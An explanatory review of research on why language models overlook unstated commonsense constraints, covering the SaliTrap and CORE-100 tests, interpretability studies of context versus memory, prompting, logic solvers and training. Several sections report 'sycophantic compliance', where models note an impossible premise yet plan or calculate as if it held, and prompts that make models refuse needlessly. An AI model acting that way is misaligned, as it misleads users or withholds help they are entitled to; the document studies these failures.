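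A correct answer to the direct question doesn't settle whether the knowledge was missing or unused, because the question mentions where the car is, and the model's mistake was failing to think of the car. Knowledge can also be weak rather than absent. In the example with invented probabilities, "rotten" made "inedible" more likely, but still less likely than "edible". A model like that might answer an easy direct question correctly and fail a harder one.

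### Carrying sand in a funnel

The researchers behind *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* compared the two explanations with SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 requests from July 2026. Each request rests on an impossible premise and contains about six numbers on average, which invite the model to calculate. There are four types of trap:

- **Missing prerequisite** (195 requests). Someone has to move 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, 8 kilograms at a time, and asks how many trips this will take. The sand would run out of the bottom.
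- **Environmental mismatch** (164). An expedition wants the cheapest way to navigate through a strong magnetic field. The request lists the prices of compasses, which don't work there.
- **Violations of time or biology** (301). Someone plans to start studying in two days to raise their score in an exam whose results are already out.
- **Rule mismatch** (485). A shopper wants to pay a supermarket with tokens from an amusement park and asks how much change to expect.

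A language model graded the answers. To avoid the trap, a model had to point out the problem and decline to plan or calculate as if the premise were true. Claude Opus 4.7 did best among 12 models, avoiding 54.8% of the traps, and eight models avoided fewer than 30%. The table gives percentages for seven of them, and its last column is derived from the published rates.

| | Avoided the trap | Noted it early but complied | "Sycophancy index" | Complied, out of all recognised traps |
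|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8 | 13.5 | 53.1 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5 | 21.7 | 68.2 | 28 |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1 | 44.0 | 86.2 | 56 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.9 | 42.4 | 81.8 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 | 16.1 | 48.0 | 28 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.4 | 33.2 | 78.2 | 58 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8 | 23.8 | 66.4 | 53 |

### Noticing the problem and calculating anyway

Models failed in three ways. Some never mentioned the problem, some mentioned it only after they had started on the numbers, and some mentioned it early but did the task anyway. The researchers call the last of these sycophantic compliance, and their sycophancy index is meant to show how often a model complies once it has recognised the trap:

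Sycophancy index = C / (C + L)

C is the number of answers in which the model noted the problem early and complied, and L is the number in which it noted the problem late. The formula leaves out A, the number in which the model recognised the trap and avoided it, although these are the clearest cases of recognition. The share of all recognised traps in which the model complied is C / (A + C + L).

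For GLM-5.1, C is 44.0% of the requests, L about 7% and A 27.1%. The index leaves out A and is therefore 86%, but with A included, the model complied in only about 56% of the cases it recognised. The researchers describe these cases as rare, yet GLM-5.1 mentioned the problem at some point in about 78% of its answers. With A included, DeepSeek V4 Pro complied slightly more often than GLM-5.1.

Complying is also not always harmful. Suppose an assistant warns that a funnel won't hold sand and adds that moving 300 kilograms, 8 kilograms at a time, would take 38 trips. The answer fails the test, but the user still gets the warning.

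A worse failure is to mention the decisive fact and then give advice that ignores it. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports 20 answers to the car-wash question from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was given a long set of instructions like those companies write for their assistants. Seven answers mentioned that the car must be at the car wash, and six recommended driving, but only two did both. If mentioning the car had no effect on the recommendation, about two answers would be expected to do both (20 × 7/20 × 6/20 = 2.1). Twenty answers are too few to show that there was no effect, and the program that counted mentions searched for set phrases, so it may have missed some. Still, the pattern resembles that of GPT-5-mini on DERELAB, which often labelled an update correctly and then gave the wrong conclusion.

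### How the requests were chosen

SaliTrap's failure rates don't show how often models make such mistakes in everyday use, because the researchers kept only requests that made a model fail. They tested each draft on a model, and if it spotted the trap too easily, another model rewrote the request to hide the trap better. They then ran each surviving request five more times and kept it only if the failure was stable. The researchers say they designed the test to expose weaknesses.

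They used Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in turn for these trials, and all four were also among the 12 models in the final test. This probably lowered the four models' scores relative to the other eight, much as WinoVenti's filter put BERT-large at a disadvantage. Claude Opus 4.7 still came first, so its lead is probably real.

The set also has no matched requests with a possible premise, such as carrying the sand in a bucket, so a model that objected to every request would avoid every trap.

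Models did worse on requests that contained more numbers for all four types of trap. The researchers conclude that each extra number makes the trap harder to avoid. But they compared different requests instead of adding numbers to the same one, so the requests with more numbers may have been harder for other reasons.

### Asking about the funnel directly

To find out whether the knowledge was missing, the researchers took the cases in which four of the models had noted the problem and complied, and asked about each one again in three ways. In the first, they warned the model that the request might contain an impossible premise and told it to check for one first. In the second, they told the model that the request did contain an impossible premise and asked it to identify it. In the third, they left out the request and asked only about the underlying fact. The table shows the percentage of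 answers that were now fully correct.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-R1 | GLM-5.1 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 60.1 | 89.6 | 98.8 | 92.9 |
| Told there is a trap | 95.5 | 90.4 | 98.9 | 92.8 |
| Fact alone | 94.1 | 91.3 | 96.5 | 90.1 |

The researchers conclude that models have the necessary common sense and that the framing of the task suppresses it. The results support this for the cases they tested, but when a model has just written that a funnel won't hold sand, asking it again mostly confirms what its first answer already showed it knew.

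Missing knowledge is more likely in the cases where a model never mentioned the problem, but the researchers did not ask about those again. Judging by the published rates, these cases make up about 42% of all requests for DeepSeek-R1. The cases they did ask about account for only a fifth of DeepSeek-R1's failures and a quarter of Claude Opus 4.6's.

The direct questions were also easy to pass because the correct verdict was always that the thing is impossible, so a model could get every verdict right without knowing anything about funnels. The question about the fact alone may have contained the answer, because the researchers define the underlying fact as a statement of the impossibility. But a model also had to give a sound explanation, and to find the trap when told there was one, so scores above 90% are unlikely to come from agreement alone. The test could have ruled this out by including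 statements that are true, such as that a bucket can hold sand.

Other evidence that models often have the knowledge comes from tests that state the constraint. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li and colleagues added a sentence stating the hidden constraint to each of 100 scenarios. Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 76.2% to 94.4%. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 69.4%, so the content of the added sentence made the difference. The model could apply the constraint once it was stated, but this doesn't show that it already had that knowledge. A direct question has to test that.

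### Why DeepSeek V4 Pro does well on one test and badly on another

DeepSeek V4 Pro avoided only 14.4% of SaliTrap's traps, but it was the most selective of the ten models on CORE-100, the set of minimal pairs about hidden constraints. CORE-100 offers two actions, one of which is right, so a model comparing them only has to see, for example, that a couch is too heavy to carry. SaliTrap's requests offer no correct option, so the model has to reject the question even though the user has asked for a number or a plan.

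The scoring also differs. DeepSeek V4 Pro noted the problem early but still complied in 33.2% of its SaliTrap answers, and noted it late in about 9%. Both kinds of answer count as failures. Its recognition rate is about 57% when these answers are added to the traps it avoided. If the test had asked it to choose between "use the funnel" and "use something else", it might have got many of the failed items right.

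This can't be the whole explanation, since the model never mentioned the problem in about 43% of its answers. Some of the remaining difference probably comes from the choice of items. SaliTrap kept requests that made models fail, while CORE-100 kept scenarios on which people agreed, without using any model's answers.

### What happens between the layers

Questions and answers can show that a model has some knowledge, but not why it didn't use it. For that, researchers have to look inside. A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a series of layers. In each layer, units called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. A second component then works on each token separately and can add facts that the model learned in training. Each layer adds its results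 to the existing list:

new list = old list + what attention adds + what the second component adds

After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list of numbers into a score for every possible next word. Stored associations and information from the context both add to that list, so one can raise a word's score while the other lowers it.

Some methods only read the lists. They provide correlational evidence, showing that information is present or that it tends to accompany a certain answer. Other methods change part of the computation and check whether the answer changes. As *Represented but misread* (2026) explains, researchers can repeat a model's computation with and without such an intervention. If the answer differs, the intervention caused the difference.

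### Apple or Google?

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used 10,000 prompts that contradict a familiar fact. One prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google", followed by the same sentence without its last word. The model can complete it with "Apple" from memory or "Google" from the context. GPT-2, a small model with 12 layers, gave the word from the context 96% of the time.

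To follow the competition, the researchers converted the list at each layer into word scores, as if that layer were the last. They describe the following sequence:

1. In the early layers, the list for "iPhone" favours "Apple", and the list for the word "Google" favours "Google".
2. Attention heads copy both kinds of information to the final token, where the scores of both words rise from layer to layer.
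3. After the fifth layer, "Google" pulls ahead, mainly because several heads copy it from the context.
4. Near the end, two heads lower the score of "Google". They do little to raise the score of "Apple", so the stored fact wins mainly when the model suppresses its rival.

This sequence is correlational, and the method can be misleading in early layers, but the evidence that the two heads matter is causal. When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to "Google" by five, GPT-2 gave the stored fact in 50% of cases instead of 4%. The same change to three heads in Pythia, a larger model, raised the share from 30% to 50%.

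The context usually determined the answer here, whereas BERT-large usually ignored "rotten". One likely reason is that the model can copy "Google" from the prompt but has to infer "inedible", which is not in the sentence about the rotten apple.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found strong signs of such copying. When they replaced the repeated sentence with a question about which company developed the iPhone, GPT-2 gave the stored fact about 50% of the time, up from 5%. The new wording had about as much effect as the change to the two heads.

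A replication study reproduced the main results in GPT-2 and Pythia but found problems. More than half of the prompts concerned cars, computers and similar products, whose names often begin with the maker's name, as in "Honda Aviator". The early signal for the stored fact may therefore come from the product name rather than from memory. In the newer Llama 3.1 8B, changing the most influential attention heads raised the share of answers that gave the stored fact only from 15% to 22%.

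Later work also suggests that no fixed set of heads decides between memory and context. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes research in which heads that favoured one source switched to the other after a slight change in the degree of conflict. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) studied a related problem, where a model has learned two inconsistent facts about the same thing. In all four models, the final layers often settled the conflict, but they found no heads that did so in general. Their interventions also worked much less well for facts about real people and things than for facts about invented ones.

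The competition between context and learned knowledge seems to be widespread, even if the attention heads involved vary. According to *Task Matters* (2025), every model tested did worse when the answer had to contradict what the model had learned, except in tasks that required no knowledge. This evidence comes only from the models' answers, but it fits the idea that models easily follow the context when they only have to copy from it.

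### Context that arrives too late

A model can also draw the right inference from the context and still not use it. In *Racing Thoughts* (2024), Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun mentioned a fishing rod and then a bank, and asked Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, whether the bank was a financial institution. In other prompts, they renamed a country's capital or described a soldier as someone's grandmother. The model did well on these questions, but its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers inserted unrelated sentences.

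They explain the errors as a race between two processes that run through the same layers. In one, the token "bank" takes in information about the fishing rod and comes to represent a riverbank. In the other, the question's tokens take in information from "bank". If this happens before the meaning of "bank" is settled, the question's tokens may pick up the financial meaning. The representation of "bank" may become correct a few layers later, but by then the question's tokens have largely stopped taking in information from it.

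Some of the evidence is correlational. The question tokens attended most to "bank" in the middle layers, and correct and incorrect answers became distinguishable by about layer 20, roughly halfway through the network.

Several interventions support the explanation causally:

- **Blocking attention.** When the researchers stopped the other tokens from reading the clue about the fishing rod, accuracy fell. When they blocked the unrelated sentences, it rose. Both changes worked only in about the first half of the layers.
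- **Copying from an easier prompt.** They took the list for "bank" from a prompt without unrelated sentences and inserted it into the harder prompt. Accuracy rose.
- **Copying from a later layer.** They took the list for "bank" from a later layer of the same prompt and inserted it into an earlier one. Accuracy rose again, which suggests that the model had worked out the meaning but too late.

The last result might have come from the extra processing that the copied list received. To check, the researchers held the list fixed until it reached the layer it came from, and accuracy improved about as much. Random changes to the list helped far less.

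The size of these improvements is harder to interpret, because the researchers tried many layers for each pair of questions and counted a success if any layer worked. The interventions therefore show that a better-timed list can repair an answer, but not how many errors come from bad timing. Nobody could use them in their current form to fix an assistant, because that would require knowing in advance which word to change and where.

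The race may help explain why writing out steps sometimes works. Once a model has written "this is a riverbank", it can use that conclusion from the first layer onwards when it produces the next word. Lepori and colleagues did not test this. Their explanation also applies less directly to the car wash, because that question contains no clue like the fishing rod, so the model has to supply the constraint itself.

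### Looking for a constraint that nobody mentions

*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* looks for such unstated constraints inside two open models. Li and colleagues trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to detect whether the constraint applied in a scenario from the list of numbers the model computes for the final token. The probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. But its signal correlated only weakly with the models' preference for the right answer (0.13 and 0.22). They conclude that the models know the constraint but often don't use it.

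However, a probe can succeed for other reasons. The scenarios apparently came from HOB, the forerunner of CORE-100. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li and colleagues report that only 4 of 100 HOB pairs met their later standard for minimal pairs, so a probe could learn to recognise differences in topic or length. This would also explain why its signal had so little to do with the answers. Probing CORE-100's minimal pairs would be a better test, which the researchers name as a natural next step.

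The baseline also affects how to interpret a probe score. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) reports on probes that predicted which ingredients a model would avoid in a recipe. The best probe was right about 84% of the time. Always giving the more common answer overall would score 65%, but giving the more common answer for each ingredient would score 77.4%, so the probe had captured only a little information about the particular dish.

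Even a highly accurate probe doesn't show how to correct a model. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), probes separated hazardous from harmless cases almost perfectly, although the model missed many of the hazards. The most successful intervention left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected.

Li and colleagues also tested causation by taking the model's list of numbers for the final token from a prompt that stated the constraint and inserting it into the matching prompt that left the constraint unstated. In Qwen3-14B, this raised the average preference for the right answer from 1.40 to 7.78 on a logarithmic scale, equivalent to odds rising from about 4:1 to about 2,400:1. In scenarios without the constraint, the same insertion changed the preference by only 0.84, so it did not simply push the model towards the cautious action everywhere.

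This shows that Qwen3-14B can use information about the constraint when given it, but not that the information was already there in the original prompt, because the inserted list came from a text that stated the constraint explicitly.

In GPT-OSS-20B, the same intervention had almost no effect, changing the preference by −0.07. Li and colleagues infer that this model represents the constraint but doesn't use it to choose an answer. Yet GPT-OSS-20B answered 94.1% of the questions correctly when the text stated the constraint, compared with 76.5% when it didn't, so the information must affect the answer somehow. The researchers changed only one token in one layer, and they acknowledge that changing several layers might have worked.

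## Do newer models, prompting or further training remove the failures?

Companies have replaced many of the models in the tests described so far. If the newer models no longer make these mistakes, there is less need for special instructions, outside tools or extra training.

### From 42% to 87% on SimpleBench

SimpleBench is a 2024 test of everyday reasoning with published scores for several generations of models. It has 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, including trick questions, according to the *SimpleBench* page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Each question has six options, so guessing would score about 17%. A model's score is its average accuracy over five attempts at every question.

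| | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 17.8 |
| o1-preview, the best model at launch | 41.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 version | 62.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 |
| Claude Fable | 81.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6 |
| People | 83.7 |

SimpleBench is subtitled "Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models". Humans scored higher than Claude Fable on it, but not higher than Claude Fable 5.1. The score for Claude Fable 5.1 comes from the website Tabbit, which cites the public leaderboard.

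The model's 3-point lead over people may be due to chance, because both scores are imprecise. The human score comes from nine people who answered only some of the questions, and the model's score, based on 213 questions, has a margin of error of up to about 5 points. The rise from 42% to 87% is far too large to be due to chance.

The test's makers also tried a prompt designed for it, which helped only slightly, and they concluded that "fundamental limitations remain". Newer models have since doubled the best score at launch, so those limitations were specific to the models of the time. But even the standard prompt helps somewhat, since it tells the model that it always picks "the most realistic answer". The test also has no matched questions without a trick, so part of the rise could come from models learning to expect one.

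Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the progress. Extended thinking raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 44.9% to 46.4%, a much smaller gain than Qwen3-32B's on defeated conclusions. The reasoning model o3-mini scored 22.8%.

### Newer is not always better

SaliTrap, the set of requests with impossible premises, tested successive models from three companies. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided 54.8% of the traps, compared with 44.5% for Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.5 avoided 45.5%, compared with 41.2% for GPT-5.4. DeepSeek's score fell from 23.8% for R1 to 14.4% for the newer V4 Pro. The researchers selected the requests partly against Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and R1, which may have lowered those three models' scores. The real improvements at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the real decline at DeepSeek, may therefore be larger than measured.

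Familiar puzzles can still mislead recent models. In a well-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents. *Claude Fable 5* (3h4x, 2026) changed the question so that the bat costs $1.00, which makes the answer 10 cents. Claude Opus 4.8 answered "5" in all three runs. This informal test shows that the mistake still happened in June 2026, but not how often.

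No one appears to have published results for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 on any test of this kind, and the published tests predate these models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that Fable and Astra lead Epoch AI's index of general capability but did not meet its standard for employees on real work tasks. Such tasks require many other skills, so this result doesn't show whether the models would overlook a hidden constraint.

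### Making the model write down its goal

If a model knows that the car has to be at the car wash but doesn't use this knowledge, better instructions might be enough. Heejin Jo noticed that an interview-coaching program recommended driving to the car wash, while ordinary chat assistants recommended walking. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo tested which part of the program's instructions made the difference. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, 20 times under each of six conditions.

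| Instructions | "Drive" answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0 |
| Adviser, with facts about the user and the car | 6 |
| Adviser, with the STAR method | 17 |
| Adviser, with the STAR method and the facts | 19 |
| All of these and further background | 20 |

STAR stands for situation, task, action and result, a format people use to answer job interview questions. The format made the model write down the goal before recommending anything. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers from the fourth condition, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones.

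Jo concludes that writing down the goal puts the hidden constraint into the text, where the model can use it for the rest of its answer. This is plausible, but the model may also have described the task to suit an answer it was already likely to give. The differences between 17, 19 and 20 correct answers are small enough to be due to chance.

The facts about the user, which included that the car was in the driveway, led to only six correct answers when given alone. Li and colleagues had more success with CORE-100, their set of minimal pairs, when they stated the condition itself, for example that the couch was far too heavy to carry. All ten models then chose the right action at least 95% of the time. A model told that the couch is too heavy doesn't have to work out why that matters, as it does when told where the car is. But users can state the condition only if they have thought of it,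 and then they may not need the advice.

Jo tested only one model on one question, to which the right answer was always "drive". The experiment can't show whether the same instructions would also make the model recommend driving to a coffee shop 100 metres away.

### Reminding the model to check

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* tested three reminders on all 1,145 SaliTrap requests. The most effective was to check first whether the tools, materials and conditions would work in reality, and to stop if they wouldn't. With this reminder, GLM-5.1 avoided 57.4% of the traps, up from 25.9%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro avoided 42.5%, up from 13.4%.

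A stricter reminder, which required the model to write a one-sentence verdict on feasibility before continuing, helped less. GLM-5.1 then carried out the task without objection in only 0.2% of cases, down from 27.1%, but it avoided only 43.8% of the traps. It seems to have noticed many problems without acting on them properly. The researchers suggest that, given a fixed format, a model can write a routine verdict that has little effect on the rest of its answer.

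The SaliTrap paper concludes that simple prompting largely corrects the bias. However, every request in SaliTrap has an impossible premise, so a model that became suspicious of all requests would also score better.

### Do the gains survive paired scoring?

Li and colleagues tested three prompts on four models, using every CORE-100 scenario with and without the constraint. They told the models to think step by step, to list the conditions for achieving the goal, or to break the goal into steps and resources. They preregistered the twelve comparisons with the models' usual performance, fixing the analysis in advance.

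Only one of the twelve estimates showed a reliable improvement in selectivity after correction for the number of comparisons. Breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.041. Six of the estimates were negative.

The table shows the results of the three experiments. The scores for the car-wash question and SaliTrap are percentages of correct answers, and those for CORE-100 are selectivity.

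| Test | Model | Instruction | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-wash question | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Use the STAR method | 0% | 85% |
| SaliTrap | GLM-5.1 | Check feasibility | 25.9% | 57.4% |
| SaliTrap | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Check feasibility | 13.4% | 42.5% |
| CORE-100 | DeepSeek R1 | Break down the goal | 0.843 | 0.884 |
| CORE-100 | GPT-5.4 | List the conditions | 0.610 | 0.566 |

The results conflict partly because the first two tests contain only cases where the constraint applies. A prompt that makes a model more cautious everywhere raises its score on such tests without making it better at telling when the constraint applies.

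The effect was small in GPT-5.4. When it had to list the conditions, it chose the constrained action 0.4 percentage points more often in scenarios with the constraint and 4.9 points more often in scenarios without it. A fourth prompt, which Li and colleagues analysed separately, told models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1's over-activation rose from about 12% to 43%, but its score on the constrained versions fell by only 0.3 points, so the prompt would have seemed almost harmless if only constrained cases had been tested.

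However, one-sided scoring can't explain the whole conflict. All the constraints GPT-5.4 missed on CORE-100 were presence constraints, the kind that Jo's instructions seemed to fix. GPT-5.4 could have gained more than eight points on the constrained versions, but each of the three main prompts raised that score by only 0.4 points. Even by the standard of the car-wash experiment, these prompts did little for GPT-5.4.

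The answer format may be another reason. CORE-100 requires the choice on the first line, so a model that doesn't reason before it replies must choose before listing any conditions. The STAR method puts the steps before the answer. But breaking down the goal lowered accuracy on the constrained versions by 5.4 points for GPT-OSS-120B, which can reason before it replies. The benefit may also depend on the model or on the prompt's wording, as Li and colleagues tried only one version of each prompt.

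### When the overall score hides a loss

A test needs to include both kinds of case and report a separate score for each. Li and colleagues also used HOB, their earlier set of 500 prompts, to test the instruction to list conditions. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model answered correctly in all ten attempts, with and without the instruction.

| | All 500 prompts | With constraint | Without constraint |
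|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.8 → 74.8 | 71.8 → 82.4 | 58.9 → 70.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.2 → 57.8 | 66.9 → 57.0 | 28.4 → 58.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.6 → 74.8 | 84.5 → 84.5 | 60.3 → 61.7 |

Llama 4 Scout's overall score rose by 6.6 points, but the whole gain came from cases without a hidden constraint. When a constraint applied, it did almost 10 points worse. The instruction seems to have made it less cautious, the opposite of what happened to DeepSeek R1. This might still be a good trade, because the gain was three times as large as the loss, but it doesn't fix the model's failure to notice constraints.

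GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds of case, so a general shift towards or away from caution can't explain the gain. Yet the same instruction lowered its selectivity on CORE-100. Li and colleagues say they can't trace the disagreement to one cause, because the two tests differ in their pairs, answer format and scoring. HOB also rewards consistency, since it requires ten correct answers out of ten. A prompt could therefore raise the score by making a model that was already usually right answer more consistently.

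### Leaving the exceptions to a logic program

Another approach is to let a language model translate the problem into formal rules and have a separate program draw the conclusions. Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, used answer set programming (ASP), a programming language for rules with exceptions. The example of Tweety takes three lines:

flies(X) :- bird(X), not penguin(X).

bird(tweety).

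penguin(tweety).

The symbol ":-" means "if", and "not" means that the program can't derive what follows. So under the first line, X flies if X is a bird and the program can't derive that X is a penguin. Without the third line, the program derives that Tweety flies. With it, the condition "not penguin(tweety)" fails, so the program no longer derives that Tweety flies. It doesn't derive that Tweety can't fly either, because that would need another rule.

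In Ishay and Lee's system, a language model writes such a program from an ordinary description of the problem. A solver, software that works out what follows from the rules, runs the program and returns the result or an error message. The model then accepts the result or revises the program, repeating this until it accepts a result or reaches the revision limit.

When default rules conflict, the solver can return several answer sets, each a consistent set of conclusions. For Richard Nixon, who was a Quaker and a Republican, one set would make him a pacifist and another would not. Cautious questions are about what holds in every answer set, and permissive questions are about what holds in at least one. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The first two rows are from MultiLogicNMR, a test of default reasoning. The third is from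 BoardgameQA, where the rule that has priority is given when two conflict.

| | Model alone | First program | After revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious questions | 59.0 | 80.7 | 90.5 |
| Permissive questions | 52.9 | 80.3 | 81.0 |
| BoardgameQA | 84.7 | 57.6 | 82.4 |

Ishay and Lee describe self-correction as the main source of their system's success. That is true of their tests as a whole, which include logic puzzles and planning, but most of the gain on MultiLogicNMR came from the first program. On BoardgameQA, writing programs lowered the models' accuracy overall, and revisions recovered most of the loss. The four reasoning models improved there, from 88.0% to 92.0%, while DeepSeek V3, which is not a reasoning model, did much worse.

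The choice of logic greatly affected accuracy. When the models wrote rules for a solver based on classical logic instead, they scored about 35% on both kinds of MultiLogicNMR question, close to the 33% expected from guessing. This kind of solver has no direct way to assume that a statement is false until there is evidence that it is true, and the system usually answered "unknown".

A solver can apply only the exceptions that the model has written down. For the car wash, a model might write that one should walk to a nearby place unless something prevents it. If it doesn't add that washing a car requires the car to be there, the solver will conclude that one should walk, which follows from the rules but is wrong. Translation into rules is therefore most promising for exceptions that the text states. It doesn't solve the qualification problem, because the model still has to supply the missing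 condition. Ishay and Lee did not test hidden constraints.

### Training on problems with checkable answers

When Do and Pavlick trained small models on a mixture of exceptional cases, such as rotten apples, and ordinary ones, the models improved only slightly, perhaps because there were too few examples. A program that generates new problems and checks the answers can supply as many examples as needed. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) presents such a program for arguments that can defeat one another.

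In a simple case, one argument is that Tweety flies because birds do, and another is that he doesn't because penguins don't. A stated preference decides which argument wins. The real problems have longer chains, and further arguments can restore a defeated conclusion. In some tasks, the model must identify which claims stand, or which would change after an update. In others, it must add rules or facts so that a particular claim stands or falls, and the program checks whether the addition works.

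Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did best of the models tested. It solved 82.4% of 1,440 problems when it reasoned at length and 61.5% when it reasoned briefly. The researchers tested no Claude models or proprietary OpenAI models.

They then trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning on new problems. The program rewarded correct answers, and training adjusted the model's parameters to make such answers more likely. The table gives the model's scores in per cent before and after training. The last three tests use other researchers' questions.

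| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New ArgGYM problems | 20.4 | 53.3 |
| Tasks that require changing the arguments | 24.4 | 80.0 |
| Tasks that require analysing them | 16.4 | 26.6 |
| Strengtheners and weakeners | 82.4 | 84.4 |
| Questions about the Wumox | 70.0 | 70.2 |
| Belief-R | 49.9 | 49.6 |

The model's score on the three most complex levels, which were not part of its training, rose from 6.2% to 38.4%, so it had learned more than the problems it practised on. But it became much better at building a successful argument than at judging which conclusions stand, and judging conclusions is closer to what the everyday tests require.

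There is little evidence that the training carries over to everyday problems. The two-point gain on strengtheners and weakeners, such as the update about men with pitchforks, came partly from the model giving more answers in a readable form. On Belief-R, which includes cases like the library that might be closed, the model almost never revised its first conclusion, either before or after training. It may have read "if" literally, as other models seem to do on that test.

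On another set of 440 yes-or-no questions about default reasoning, the trained model scored 2 points lower, and lost 6.7 points on one type of question about exceptions. None of the 13 outside tests was designed to measure whether a model notices hidden constraints. Deveci and colleagues trained only one small model, once, so a larger model or more varied problems might give a different result.

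## What do the failures imply about generalisation beyond standard benchmarks?

People mostly ask chat assistants about situations that appear in no test. To handle them, a model has to generalise, which means giving right answers in cases that differ from those it learned from. Researchers usually measure common sense with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. The failures on rotten apples, car washes and altered riddles suggest a sceptical argument about what benchmark scores mean:

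1. Models score highly on standard tests of common sense.
2. Small changes to the questions, which people handle well, lower the models' scores.
3. The high scores therefore reflect associations that hold in the test data, not a grasp of the situations described.
4. So models will often fail in everyday situations that differ from the test questions.

The first two steps are observations. The third is an inference from them, and it could be wrong even if both observations are right.

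### Choosing an answer without the question

If associations are enough for a high score, a model should do well even when it can't see the question. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Li, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2022) tested this with Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from Google's DeepMind, on four multiple-choice benchmarks. The questions are about how a scene continues (HellaSwag), how to do a practical task (PIQA), how people feel or why they act (Social IQa), and which of two things a sentence refers to (WinoGrande). Gopher's answer was the option to which it gave the highest average probability per token, first with the question and then without it. The table shows its accuracy in per cent.

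| | Guessing | Options only | With the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25.0 | 57.0 | 79.1 |
| PIQA | 50.0 | 73.2 | 80.5 |
| Social IQa | 33.3 | 36.3 | 50.2 |
| WinoGrande | 50.0 | 50.8 | 71.1 |

Gopher picked the right ending for more than half of HellaSwag's scenes when it was shown only the possible endings. From the smallest of six models to Gopher, accuracy rose by 51 points when the models were shown the scene and by 31 points when they weren't. Much of the improvement with model size that looked like growing common sense therefore also appeared when the models had no situation to understand.

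Choosing the right answer without seeing the question can still take some knowledge of the world. One PIQA item offers two ways to make a bulletin board, gluing wine corks or wine bottles into a picture frame. Anyone who knows the size of a wine bottle can rule out the bottles without being told the goal. But this is knowledge of what is usually true. If a model can answer an item without the context, a correct answer doesn't show whether the model would change its answer when the context changes.

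HellaSwag has a further weakness because its makers took the right endings from existing texts but had an early GPT model write the wrong ones. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 10,042 questions in the version that researchers normally use. It found grammar or spelling errors in the wrong options for 68.6% of the questions, and wildly implausible wording for 85.1%. One wrong option recommends car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". When Chizhov and colleagues gave models the answer options without the question, the models chose the same answer as before about 68% of the time.

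They conclude that HellaSwag is a weak measure of common sense, although it still provides some useful signal. The models did not necessarily ignore the scene in 68% of cases. A reader who understood every scene perfectly and could also guess 70% of the right endings from the options alone would give the same answer with and without the scene 70% of the time. Qwen 2.5 32B had similar results, choosing the right ending about 92% of the time with the scene and 70% without it. For most items, the test can't show whether a model used the scene.

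### From one common-sense test to another

Shen and Kejriwal (2023), in *An experimental study measuring the generalization of fine‐tuned language representation models*, argue that a model with common sense should not lose much accuracy when it moves from one common-sense benchmark to another. They had tested this earlier. Kejriwal and Shen (2020), in *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on each of five benchmarks in turn and then tested it on all five. Two of them were aNLI, which asks for the better explanation of two observations, and CycIC, which covers general knowledge and simple logic. They defined the loss on each test as follows:

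Loss = (accuracy after training on the same benchmark − accuracy after training on another) / accuracy after training on the same benchmark

The losses ranged from 7% to 57%. The table shows the accuracies behind them in per cent.

| Tested on | Trained on the same benchmark | Trained on another | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| aNLI | 81.9 | 62.8 to 68.8 | 50 |
| HellaSwag | 83.5 | 49.0 to 61.1 | 25 |
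| PIQA | 75.6 | 62.8 to 70.2 | 50 |
| Social IQa | 76.9 | 49.3 to 53.1 | 33 |
| CycIC | 81.1 | 35.1 to 50.8 | 20 |

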